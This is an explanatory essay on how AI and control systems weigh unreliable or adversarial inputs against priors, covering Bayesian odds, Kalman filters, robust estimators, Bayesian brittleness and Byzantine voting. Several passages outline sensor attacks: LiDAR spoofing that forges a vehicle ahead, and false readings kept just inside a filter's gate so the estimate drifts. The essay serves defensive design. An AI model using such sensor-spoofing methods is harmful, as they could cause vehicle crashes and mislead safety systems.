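# How AI systems should treat unreliable inputs, adversarial observations and their own priors

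## Acting on inputs that may be wrong

An AI system learns about the world only through its inputs, such as camera images, radar returns, documents, the output of other software, rewards, and orders from people. Any of these can be wrong. The system's expectations, which come from its design, its training and earlier inputs, can also be wrong. Statisticians and control engineers have long worked on how to weigh inputs against expectations. The same problem now arises for language models, which read documents and web pages that somebody may have written to mislead them.

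An observation, or input, is anything the system receives about the world. The prior is the system's estimate of what is likely before the observation arrives. For example, a car's forward sensor, such as a radar or a LiDAR (which measures distances with laser pulses), may report an obstacle ahead, and the software must then brake or drive on. Driving on when the obstacle is real is a miss, while braking when the road is clear is a false alarm, which drivers know as phantom braking.

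### Noise, faults and adversaries

A false report can come from random noise, a fault or an adversary, and a remedy for one may not work against another.

Noise differs from one reading to the next, so it averages out. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a laboratory test for the origin of a Roman pot that is wrong 30% of the time. A single result is weak evidence, but if the errors are independent, the majority result of many tests will almost always be right.

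A fault pushes every reading the same way. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes one in Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks. The radar software failed to save its settings and fell back on a default that placed the radar farther to the left than it really was. Slow or stationary objects in the left lane could then register as vehicles in the truck's path. A thousand readings from that radar would be consistent and share the same error. It helps to check the device itself or compare its readings with a source that does not have the fault.

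An adversary chooses the error and can tailor it to the defence. In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker fires laser light at the sensor to make it register objects that are not there. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, describes how an attacker could forge a vehicle ahead of a self-driving car. The fake vehicle would have to appear very close to trigger hard braking directly, and forging objects within five metres remains difficult against modern sensors. The attacker therefore forges a moving vehicle at medium range and maintains it over many frames. The tracking software follows it, the prediction software extends its path into the car's own, and the planner brakes hard. A defence that checked only for implausible objects close to the car would miss this attack.

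*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes another such adaptation, an attack on the software that works out a vehicle's position by matching successive laser scans. Earlier spoofing often failed in city streets and indoor spaces, where the scans contain many real features to match. The new attack shapes its false points, in space and over time, to exploit how the matching works, and it succeeded far more often in those places.

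An error rate measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to behaviour under attack. Gunn and colleagues show why using the Rabin–Miller test for prime numbers, which some cryptographic systems depend on. Each round of the test rejects a non-prime with a probability of at least 75%, and the probability is much higher for numbers picked at random. An attacker who wants a non-prime accepted will not pick at random, so the designer has to assume only 75%.

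Some researchers treat accidental errors as if an adversary had chosen them. Mansour, in *Robust Probabilistic Inference*, a talk on joint work with Aviad Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz, models inference from partly corrupted observations as a zero-sum game between a predictor and an adversary, and suggests treating equipment failure as a worst case too. Michael Everett, an MIT researcher who works on collision avoidance, says in MIT AeroAstro's *Algorithm helps artificial intelligence systems dodge "adversarial" inputs* that the adversary "could also just be that your sensors are not great". This approach is attractive because a guarantee against the worst error within some range also covers every milder error in that range, but it makes a system more cautious than ordinary noise requires. When Everett's team assumed a large enough error in one simulated agent's view of another, the first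 agent stayed so far away from the second that it never went to its destination.

### How much a report is worth

Suppose that at a given moment there is an obstacle ahead with a probability of 1%. This is the prior, and as odds it is 1 to 99. The sensor reports an obstacle 99% of the time when there is one, and 1% of the time when there is none. Bayes' rule gives the probability after the report, the posterior. Its simplest form uses odds:

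posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the obstacle is there, divided by its probability if the obstacle is not there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives this ratio for a detector as the true positive rate over the false positive rate. Here it is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/99 by 99 gives odds of 1 to 1, so the probability of an obstacle is 50%.

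If an obstacle is present 1% of the time, and a sensor is right 99% of the time, the sensor's obstacle reports are true only half the time, which is less often than most people expect. In 10,000 moments, the sensor correctly reports 99 of the 100 obstacles, but it also raises 99 false alarms in the 9,900 moments when the road is clear.

Now add a 2% chance that someone has tampered with the sensor so that it always reports an obstacle. The two probabilities become:

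- with an obstacle: 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 = 0.9902
- without one: 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.0298

The likelihood ratio falls from 99 to about 33, and the posterior from 50% to about 25%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the second line, where a false report has become three times as likely. The report also raises the probability that the sensor has been tampered with from 2% to about 51%, because a tampered sensor always produces this report and a sound one seldom does.

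A better sensor helps only up to a point. Even if it never missed an obstacle or raised a false alarm when untampered, the ratio would still be only 1 / 0.02 = 50, for a posterior of 34%. In general, if q is the chance that tampering makes the sensor report an obstacle on a clear road, the likelihood ratio of its report cannot exceed 1/q. Halving the chance of tampering to 1% without improving the sensor also brings the ratio to about 50, so it helps as much as perfecting the sensor. The relevant chance of tampering is the chance *when the road is clear*. An attacker who wants needless braking has every reason to tamper then, so the cap will be lower than the overall rate of tampering suggests.

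The cap still applies to repeated readings, because tampering affects all of them at once. The table gives the probability of an obstacle after an unbroken run of reports, assuming that an untampered sensor's errors are independent and nothing on the road changes.

| Reports in a row | Sensor certainly sound | 2% chance of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 99% | 33% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 31% |
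| 100 | over 99.99% | 16% |

The right-hand column rises and then falls. A working sensor misses one obstacle in a hundred, so a hundred reports in a row with no misses start to suggest that the sensor is stuck on one answer.

Gunn and colleagues analysed this effect in general, calling it a hidden failure state. One of their examples is a police line-up in which every witness picks the suspect. They start from even odds of guilt and allow a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. No number of unanimous witnesses then brings the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Gunn and colleagues assumed both the 90% rate and that the bias affects every witness or none.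 The general pattern, in which the probability of guilt rises and then falls as more witnesses agree, is more robust, but it depends on a biased line-up providing no information about guilt. If witnesses at a biased line-up still pick the guilty somewhat more often than the innocent, enough agreeing witnesses will eventually push the probability back up.

They also connect the effect to the older Duhem–Quine thesis in the philosophy of science, which holds that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with the assumption that the apparatus works. An obstacle report is likewise evidence about the road and the sensor jointly, and a designer who writes down 99 for the likelihood ratio has left out the question of whether the sensor works.

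The cap shifts effort from improving measurements to protecting the measuring device. In the prime-number test, for example, more rounds can make the calculated error arbitrarily small, and a common target is 2<sup>−128</sup>. But a stray memory error could flip the one bit in the program that makes it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> over a month, more than 2<sup>80</sup> times the target. Lowering that chance requires memory that detects and corrects its own errors, because further rounds have no effect on it.

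### From belief to action

A probability of 25% does not yet settle whether to brake. That depends on what each mistake costs. Let C_false be the extra cost of braking on a clear road, compared with driving on, and C_miss the extra cost of driving on towards a real obstacle, compared with braking. If the probability of an obstacle is p, braking carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and driving on carries p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

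p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states the threshold in this form and credits the reasoning to Charles Elkan. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Elkan points out that it can therefore be best to act as if the less probable case were true. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Medicine has a similar rule for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating.

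If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for braking is a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. The suspicion of tampering halved the probability from 50% to 25%, but the car should still brake. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, braking at 25% has an expected harm of 0.75, while driving on has an expected harm of 25.

With these round numbers, the prior of 1% is just above the threshold of 0.99%, so a car with no sensor would have to stop. A reading of a clear road lets the car drive by lowering the probability of an obstacle to about 0.01%. If the feared tampering is of the opposite kind, a 2% chance that the sensor always reports a clear road, the same reading lowers the probability only to 0.03%, and the car still drives.

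Doubt about the sensor changes the action only when it moves the probability across the threshold. On a quieter road, where the prior is 0.1% and the costs are the same, the car should brake on a single report if the chance of tampering is below about 9% and drive on if it is higher. On the first road, if a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold becomes 33%. The car should then brake if the sensor is certainly sound, but drive on if there is a 2% chance that it is not.

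The right response therefore depends heavily on how much harm a false alarm does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a mirror at a junction produces a phantom obstacle in a simulated car's LiDAR data. The car brakes from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind hits it. Land Line reports that when the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into false braking in Freightliner and Western Star trucks in 2023, the complaints it had reviewed included 24 that involved a crash and one that involved a death. However, Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that the same regulator found Tesla's unexpected braking generally created no significant risk of a rear-end collision. The complaints don't prove that false braking caused the crashes, and the designers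 of a simulation can place the following car wherever they like. Still, the harm depends on the vehicle and on what is behind it, and a single fixed threshold doesn't account for that. Elkan allows the loss from an error to differ from case to case. In his card example, wrongly approving a payment costs the bank the amount of that payment.

A low threshold also makes the car easier to attack. If it brakes at a 1% chance of an obstacle, anyone who can forge a report can stop it, and calculations about the sensor can't fix that. Raising the threshold would make the attack less effective, but the car would also miss more real obstacles. The alternative is to add a second source of information that the attacker does not control.

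### Scepticism and grounding

Scepticism means giving an input less weight than it would get at face value, so that the prior or a safe default has more influence on the decision. Using a likelihood ratio of 33 when the sensor's specifications imply 99 is an example, and the car still braked. Ignoring the report would mean using a ratio of 1, which leaves the prior unchanged. Loose discussions of whether a machine should "trust its sensors" often confuse scepticism with ignoring the input.

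Grounding is the opposite tendency, where a system bases its beliefs and actions on current inputs even when they conflict with its prior. A car relies on grounding when it brakes for a reported obstacle on a stretch of road where it has never encountered one.

In work on language models, "grounded" usually has a narrower meaning. An answer is grounded if the documents supplied with the question support it. Many of the sample tasks in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark for this ability, include the instruction to answer "using only the information provided in the context". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores that ability separately from recall of facts learned in training, and a model's two scores can differ widely. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62% on grounding and 31% on recall, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36% and 57%. A high grounding score shows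 that a model keeps to the document, not that the document is true. That difference becomes important when the text contradicts what the model learned in training.

A system that doubts one source always has to rely on another. Nagata and colleagues defend against their own attack by checking the laser scans against the vehicle's inertial sensors, which estimate its position from its own motion. They report that this detects the spoofing and reduces the error in position. But the result then depends on the inertial sensors, whose errors accumulate as the vehicle moves. Where there is no second sensor, the system has to rely more on its prior. An attacker with a laser cannot forge a prior on the spot, but a prior can easily be out of date or come from the wrong roads. For example, obstacles might really be present 10% of the time on a street with building works. A doubted report that meant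 a 25% chance of an obstacle on the ordinary road would mean 79% there, but a car still using a prior of 1% would compute 25%.

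## How much a new measurement should change an estimate

The obstacle report in the earlier example was either true or false, but most sensors report a quantity, such as a distance or a speed, and a reading can be a little wrong or wildly wrong. The system has to decide how far to move its estimate towards the reading. The usual method is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates a changing quantity from a series of noisy measurements. Aircraft, ships and spacecraft use it to navigate.

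### The Kalman filter in one variable

Suppose a car uses a filter to track the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead. The filter keeps an estimate of the distance and a variance, which is the expected squared error of that estimate. It processes each new reading in three steps.

1. Predict. A model of the motion carries the last estimate forward, here to 10 m. The variance grows by an amount Q, the process noise, which allows for whatever the model leaves out. Suppose this gives a variance P of 4, or a typical error of 2 m.
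2. Compare. The sensor reads 16 m, so the difference from the prediction, called the residual, is 6 m. The designer has set the variance of the sensor's noise, R, to 1.
3. Correct. The estimate moves towards the reading by a fraction K of the residual. K is the Kalman gain:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × residual

new variance = (1 − K) × P

Here K is 4/5 = 0.8, the new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 14.8 m, and the variance falls to 0.8. This is Bayes' rule with the prediction as the prior, when the errors in both the prediction and the reading are normally distributed.

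K depends only on P and R, not on the residual, so a reading of 1,000 m gets the same weight as a reading of 10.5 m. The quality of the update therefore depends on how well the designer chose P and R.

If the designer wrongly sets R to 16, K falls to 4/20 = 0.2 and the estimate moves only to 11.2 m. The true variance of the estimate's error is then 2.6, when it could have been 0.8. If instead the sensor's true variance is 16 and the designer sets R to 1, the error variance is 10.4, when it could have been 3.2. Both mistakes make the error variance 3.25 times as large as necessary, but the second is more dangerous. In the first case, the filter reports a variance of 3.2, which slightly overstates its error. In the second, it reports 0.8 when the true variance is 10.4, and ignoring the sensor would have given a variance of only 4.

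Too much scepticism about a new measurement is the safer error over a single step, but it can do more harm over many steps. In *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*, a report for the US Navy, Cantone and Chirkis (2019) ran a filter on readings from a vehicle moving at about a tenth of a foot per second, with a model that assumed the vehicle was standing still. When Q, the variance assigned to the model's errors, was 0.001 square feet, the estimate moved smoothly but drifted away from the true position. Larger values of Q brought the estimate closer, but at Q = 1 it almost copied the readings, so the filter served no purpose.

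The table shows the long-run results of these settings if the sensor variance stays at 0.1 square feet, as in the first experiment.

| Process noise Q (sq ft) | Gain once settled | Lag behind the vehicle (ft) | Share of the sensor's noise variance left in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 85% |

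Tuning Q only trades lag against noise. To reduce both, the designer has to correct the model, in this case by having the filter also estimate the vehicle's speed.

### Rejecting surprising readings

The gain doesn't depend on the size of the residual, so one extreme reading can ruin an estimate. Many filters therefore apply a gate, a test that discards readings too far from the prediction. The test divides the squared residual by its expected variance, P + R. If the model and the sensor behave as the designer assumed, this ratio exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a 95% gate discards any reading whose ratio is above 3.84.

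In the car example the ratio is 36/5 = 7.2, so the gate discards the reading and the estimate stays at 10 m. But the reading may have been right, for example if the vehicle 10 m ahead was a motorcycle that has just turned off and the next vehicle is 16 m away. Cantone and Chirkis warn that a gate can discard valid readings during hard manoeuvres. They mention limits of five standard deviations or more, which correspond to a ratio of at least 25, so the 16 m reading would pass and only extreme readings would fail.

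A gate gives less protection against an adversary who knows the limit. In a settled filter with R = 1 and Q = 0.5, P is 1, the gain is 0.5, and a 95% gate passes any residual up to 2.77 m. An attacker who keeps each false reading 2.7 m beyond the prediction moves the estimate by 1.35 m every time, or 13.5 m over ten readings, without any rejections. Also checking whether the residuals average out to zero would expose this attack, because ten residuals of the same sign and size are very unlikely to be noise.

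A tight gate can also prevent a filter from correcting an early error. In their final experiment, Cantone and Chirkis placed a vehicle at 1.0 foot and set the gate to reject any reading more than one standard deviation from the prediction. The ten readings averaged 0.96, but the first two were low, at 0.6 and 0.2. The filter then rejected 1.4, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8, accepted 0.6 and 0.4, and rejected 1.6. It discarded the only reading that was exactly right, and the four it kept averaged 0.45.

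Cantone and Chirkis chose that gate to show a bad setting, but a wider gate fails in the same way if P is too small, because a small P makes every residual look large. Engineers call this filter divergence. The estimate departs from the truth while the filter's own variance stays low, and the gate rejects the readings that could correct the estimate. One of the report's examples is an Earth satellite whose model omits atmospheric drag. The residuals grow until the gate rejects every measurement, and the error then grows unchecked.

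Process noise limits how long a lockout can last. After a rejection there is no correction to shrink the variance, so P grows by Q at every step and the gate widens. In the car example, a reading of 16 m passes once P reaches about 8.4. If later readings stay at 16 m and the prediction stays at 10 m, the delay depends on Q:

- with Q = 0.5, the ninth further reading passes
- with Q = 0.01, the 438th passes
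- with Q = 0, none ever does

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives about 30 camera frames per second as a typical rate for object detection on a drone. At that rate, the first delay is 0.3 seconds and the second is nearly 15 seconds, which is far too long in traffic.

The other common remedy is to reset the filter after a run of rejected readings. The filter restarts with a very large variance, so the next reading largely determines the estimate. Cantone and Chirkis list an in-flight restart among their mitigations and add that an early restart can still use the last known heading.

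Both remedies assume that a surprising reading is true if it persists. A sensor stuck at 16 m would shift the estimate exactly as fast as a real vehicle at 16 m. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, a time limit on rejecting suspect data let a false reading through.

### Giving outliers less weight

A gate can also treat two nearly identical readings very differently. In the car example, a reading of 14.3 m counts in full and moves the estimate to about 13.4 m, while a reading of 14.4 m has no effect. Robust methods avoid this by reducing the weight of an outlier gradually.

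The Kalman correction chooses the estimate that minimises the sum of two squared misfits, one to the prediction and one to the reading, each divided by its variance. Because the misfits are squared, a distant reading pulls the estimate very strongly. The statistician Peter Huber's loss function squares misfits below a threshold but grows only linearly above it, so the reading's pull stays constant beyond that point. With a threshold of one standard deviation of the sensor noise, the estimate matches the ordinary filter's for readings up to 15 m, where it reaches 14 m, and larger readings don't raise it further.

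A second approach changes the assumed noise distribution. Under a normal distribution, errors of many standard deviations are practically impossible, so a distant reading pulls the estimate strongly toward it. Student's t distribution has heavier tails, which make large errors rare but plausible, so a distant reading moves the estimate less. *Robust and Trend-following Kalman Smoothers using Student's t* (2010) argues that Huber's loss and its relatives are inadequate for large outliers, which require heavier tails. A smoother is a filter that also uses later readings to improve earlier estimates. *Robust and Trend Following Student's t Kalman Smoothers* (2013) reports that its method beats an earlier robust smoother on data with 20% or more outliers. This is the paper's own test of its method, in extreme conditions that suit it.

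The third approach gives the filter an explicit "sensor broken" state. Suppose the sensor has a 1% chance of being broken, and a broken sensor is equally likely to report anything from 0 to 100 m. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the sensor works, and the estimate is an average over the two cases. The probability that the sensor works is 98% after a reading of 16 m, but only 7% after a reading of 20 m.

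The table compares the methods, each starting from the prediction of 10 m with variance 4 and a sensor variance of 1. The Student-t row uses a scale of 1 m and four degrees of freedom, and gives the most probable distance.

| Method | Reading 12 m | 16 m | 20 m | 30 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 11.6 | 14.8 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 82.0 |
| Kalman filter with 95% gate | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
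| Huber's loss | 11.6 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Student-t noise | 11.7 | 14.6 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| "Sensor broken" state | 11.6 | 14.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

As an outlier grows, it moves the plain filter's estimate without limit. A large outlier moves the Huber estimate by a fixed 4 m and has little or no effect on the other estimates. Student-t noise and the explicit broken state best combine a response to 16 m with immunity to 100 m.

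But an adversary would send a less extreme reading than 100 m. The most damaging single reading against either of those two methods is about 17 m, which moves the estimate by roughly 5 m. One reading can move the estimate by at most 4 m with Huber's loss and 3.5 m with the gate. The methods that best handle genuine but surprising readings are therefore slightly easier to mislead with a moderately false one.

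The broken state has two advantages that the table does not show. It gives a probability that the sensor has failed, which the system can carry forward because a sensor that was broken a moment ago is probably still broken. It also shows when an average is misleading. After a reading of 18 m, the probability that the sensor works is 75%, and the average estimate is 14.8 m. But the vehicle is probably near 16.4 m if the sensor works and near 10 m if it does not. A planner does better to keep both possibilities than to act on an average that fits neither. However, the designer must describe what a broken sensor reports. A sensor that fails by sticking at a plausible value doesn't match the description used here, so the filter would treat it as working.

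### Whether the world changed or the sensor failed

The robust methods above all treat a surprising reading as probable sensor error. The 2013 paper on Student's t also tries the reverse, giving the heavy tails to the process noise. A surprising reading then counts as a sudden movement of the object, so the resulting smoother can follow sharp changes. In the car example, the same reading of 30 m leads to an estimate of 11.0 m if the designer assumes heavy tails in the sensor noise and 29.8 m if the designer assumes them in the motion.

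Gustafsson and Hendeby's lecture slides, *Kalman Filter Properties*, make the same point about residuals in general. They list errors in the system model and errors in the sensor model as the two main reasons why residuals may be larger than the filter's variance implies. *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (2025) presents a filter that limits the damage from both. The paper attributes measurement outliers to occasional sensor malfunctions, and process-noise outliers to sudden shocks or to forces that the model omits. But a filter that tolerates both causes still needs more information to tell which one produced a particular large residual.

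Later readings often distinguish a momentary glitch from a real jump, because only the jump persists. A system can therefore estimate a sensor's reliability during use. A simple method is to raise R, the assumed variance of the sensor's noise, when its recent readings have been far from the predicted values.

The size of the residuals alone does not show whether the gain should rise or fall. In the settled filter from the gating example (R = 1, Q = 0.5, gain 0.5, no gate), the squared residuals should average 2. Suppose the average rises to 12.7. The sensor's noise variance may have risen from 1 to 9, in which case the gain should fall to about 0.21. Or the object may have become more erratic, with process noise rising to 8.5, in which case the gain should rise to about 0.90. A filter that always responded by raising R would give the sensor less weight in the second case, when it should give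 it more.

The order of the residuals separates these two cases. With a noisier sensor, successive residuals tend to have opposite signs, because the filter moves the estimate too far towards one reading and then has to move it back. With a more erratic object, they tend to have the same sign, because the estimate lags behind the object. The correlation between neighbouring residuals is about −0.21 in the first case and +0.42 in the second, so a few hundred readings would be enough to tell them apart.

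That test assumes that the sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next. A fault that adds a constant error breaks the assumption, and then no amount of data from that sensor helps. Suppose

reading = true distance + offset + noise

Adding 6 m to the distance and subtracting 6 m from the offset leaves every reading unchanged. The sensor's data fit "the vehicle is 6 m farther away" and "the sensor now reads 6 m too high" equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If real jumps of this size happen ten times as often as such faults, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of a jump, no matter how many readings the sensor takes.

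The prior can be quite informative, because a designer may know that no vehicle can cover 6 m in a thirtieth of a second, or that a certain radar tends to fail in a certain way. But this knowledge comes from outside the sensor's readings, and an attacker who has it can make the false distance change at a believable speed. To tell a fault from a real change by measurement, the system needs a second source that does not share the fault, such as another sensor that can override the first.

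### When the model is slightly wrong

Every method so far depends on a probability model of the readings, and every such model is an approximation. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that a nearly correct model can still give a completely wrong answer.

Their theorem concerns quantities that vary continuously. Two models are close in its sense if they assign almost the same probability to every event, that is, if the total variation distance between them is small. The theorem applies to any model that meets a weak condition, any amount of data and any tolerance above zero. If the measurements are fine enough, some models within that tolerance of the original give posterior estimates as low as the quantity could possibly be, and others as high. Two people with almost identical models and the same data can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

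Two models that agree on nearly everything can give very different estimates from the same observation. For example, someone wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, and observes a single value, 0.5. Under the first model, the estimated mean is 0.5. The second model differs only in a tiny interval around 0.5, where it makes an observation a billion times less likely unless the mean is very close to 1. Because the observation fell in that interval, the second model rules out almost every mean except those near 1, and the estimate moves there.

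Owhadi and colleagues then asked what happens if a rule forbids such gaps. They required every model to give the observed data a probability within a factor α of a common reference, and estimated the chance that the unknown quantity exceeds a threshold. Before the data, the highest estimate any allowed prior could give was 0.5. With α = 1, all the models give the data the same probability, so this upper bound stays at 0.5 and nobody can learn anything from the data. The bound rises to 0.8 with α = 2 and to 0.99 with α = 10. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

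The data can shift the bound, expressed as odds, by a factor of α², because one model may make the data α times as likely as the reference does and another only 1/α times as likely. If the tolerance applies to each reading separately, these factors multiply, so more data makes the worst case worse. With a tolerance of 10% per reading, the formula gives a bound of 0.55 after one reading, 0.87 after ten and more than 0.999 after fifty.

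The main objection came the same year from Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*. They accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion, because the extreme models have gaps exactly where the data turned out to be. Nobody could write down such a model before seeing the data or believe it afterwards. Their example has four data points between 0.15 and 0.40, for which an ordinary model gives an estimate of 0.26. Gaps at those four points can push the estimate close to 1, but under the remaining values, such as 0.99, the data had a probability of about 10<sup>−38</sup>.

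The statistician Michael Evans raises a different objection in his review of *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), a companion paper by Owhadi and Scovel. He points out that real instruments have limited range and precision, so real data can take only finitely many values. He would distrust any paradox that disappears when everything is finite. He also suspects that the set of priors is too large for its worst case to be very informative.

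In reply to some of this criticism, Owhadi and colleagues argue that worst cases in this kind of sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, so anyone who dismisses them for that reason has to dismiss the whole method. They also argue that the bad models are not isolated, since the directions in which the answer is unstable multiply as data accumulate. The two sides disagree less about precision than they seem to. In the comments on *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) agree that dividing the data into coarse enough steps restores robustness, though the estimate then can't approach the truth as closely. Larry Wasserman, another statistician, wrote in December 2013 that in his opinion these challenges to Bayesian inference remained unanswered (Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*).

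Wallstrom and Higdon make the stronger argument about noise and ordinary faults. A designer who misjudges a sensor's noise does not accidentally put gaps in the model at exactly the next four readings. Their objection is weaker against an adversary, who can match the data to the model's flaws instead of matching the model to the data. The attacker can search the fixed model for readings to which it assigns badly wrong probabilities, then supply those readings.

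Small errors can also build up over many readings in practice, even without gaps or an attacker. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, consider an experiment that succeeds half the time but whose slightly corrupted records show a success rate of 51%. If exactly 51% of the recorded trials are successes, their formula for the ordinary posterior gives the true rate a probability of about 92% after 10,000 trials, but less than one in a million after 100,000.

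Their remedy is to condition on the true data being close to the recorded data, instead of equal to them. In practice, they raise the likelihood to a power below one, which caps the effective number of trials. A cap of 1,250 tolerates a shift of about two percentage points. The probability that the true rate is one half then stays near 96% however many trials there are. If the recorded rate is 56%, that probability falls below 1%, so the method still detects a real departure.

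Process noise, Q, has a similar effect in a Kalman filter. If Q is zero and the model treats the object as stationary, the thousandth reading gets a weight of about a thousandth, so new evidence barely changes the estimate. Any positive Q stops the gain from falling to zero. With both methods, if the data were cleaner than the designer feared, the estimate is less certain than it could have been.

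## Combining several sensors when some may be false

A distance sensor's readings alone can't show whether the distance ahead has changed or the sensor has developed an offset. A second sensor can help tell these apart, but a system with several sensors needs a rule for combining their readings, and some rules let a false reading do far more damage than others.

Suppose three sensors measure a car's speed and report 100, 102 and 400 km/h. The mean is about 201 km/h, which is far from every reading. The median, the middle reading in order of size, is 102 km/h. If the faulty sensor had reported 4,000 km/h, the mean would be about 1,401 km/h and the median would still be 102 km/h.

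The median also fails if an attacker makes two of three sensors report 400 and 401 km/h while the third reports 100, because the median is then 400 km/h. Statisticians describe this limit with the breakdown point, the smallest share of readings that someone must falsify to push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. The breakdown point is 1/n for the mean of n readings, because one false reading is enough, and about one half for the median.

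No rule that treats the sensors alike can do better. Readings of 100, 400 and 401 could come from a car at 100 km/h with two false sensors or a car at 400 km/h with one false sensor, and the readings alone are not enough to tell which.

As long as false readings are a minority, the median also limits the effect of less extreme forgeries, because it always lies between the lowest and highest sound readings. An attacker who controls one sensor can therefore move the estimate only between 100 and 102 km/h. If all three sensors are sound and their noise is normally distributed, the median is less precise than the mean, with a variance about 35% larger.

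A system with two sensors can tell that one of them is wrong, but not which one. A system with only one sensor can't tell when it is wrong, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where flight-control software acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

### How many sources are enough

The number of sources needed depends on who does the voting and on what the designer knows about the system.

| Setting | Requirement | Main assumptions |
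|---|---|---|
| One central voter, f false sensors | 2f + 1 sensors | All sensors measure the same quantity, and the voter works and receives every reading unaltered |
| Separate computers that must agree, f of them faulty | 3f + 1 computers | Messages are unsigned but arrive on time, and each receiver knows who sent them |
| A system that changes over time, q attacked sensors | The state stays observable without any 2q of the sensors | The system follows a known linear model, there is no noise, and the attacked sensors stay the same |

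A central voter that takes the median can tolerate f false sensors if at least f + 1 others are sound. But a single voter can fail, so a critical system may use several computers that vote separately. These computers must agree on the readings, or one may brake while another accelerates.

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in 1982 that three computers cannot guarantee that the sound ones will agree on a reading if one of the three is faulty. Suppose A, B and C each read a speed sensor and pass the reading on, but A is faulty and sends 100 to B and 400 to C. When B and C compare what they received, B has 100 from A and a message from C that A sent 400. B would have the same messages if A were sound and C had altered the reading, and in that case B should use 100. Since B cannot distinguish the two cases, it should use 100 in both. By the same reasoning C should use 400,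 so the two sound computers end up with different speeds.

A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each take the median of three versions of A's reading, one received directly and two relayed. If A is faulty, they all hold the same three versions and get the same median. If C is faulty instead, B and D each hold two correct versions out of three, so their median is A's actual reading. If messages are signed so that C cannot alter A's reading without detection, 2f + 1 computers are enough again.

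Neither result uses any knowledge of how the measured system moves. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) adds this knowledge in the form of a known linear model, such as that of a car moving at constant speed. If an attacker controls q sensors, an algorithm that doesn't know which ones can recover the true state if and only if the state remains observable after any 2q sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings, taken over time, still determine it uniquely.

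To see why the number is 2q, suppose that only 2q sensors would give different readings in two possible states, and split those sensors into two groups of q. If the first state is real, an attacker who controls the first group can make it report what it would in the second state. If the second state is real, an attacker who controls the second group can make it report what it would in the first state. The readings are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which state is real.

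For example, two readings of a car's position at different times also reveal its speed, but speed readings don't reveal where it started. To determine both position and speed despite one attacked sensor, the car therefore needs three position sensors, however many speedometers it has. If only the speed matters, one position sensor and two speedometers are enough, because a difference in speed eventually appears in all three. When every sensor measures the same fixed quantity, the condition reduces to 2q + 1 sensors, as for the central voter.

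This theorem allows attacks of any size, but its other assumptions are strong. It assumes sensors have no noise, but real sensors do, and that noise can hide a small forgery. It also assumes that the set of attacked sensors stays fixed, which Fawzi and colleagues defend by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. Finding the attacked set by trial is slow, since there are 142,506 ways to choose five sensors out of thirty. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method adapted from compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing signals in which most entries are zero.

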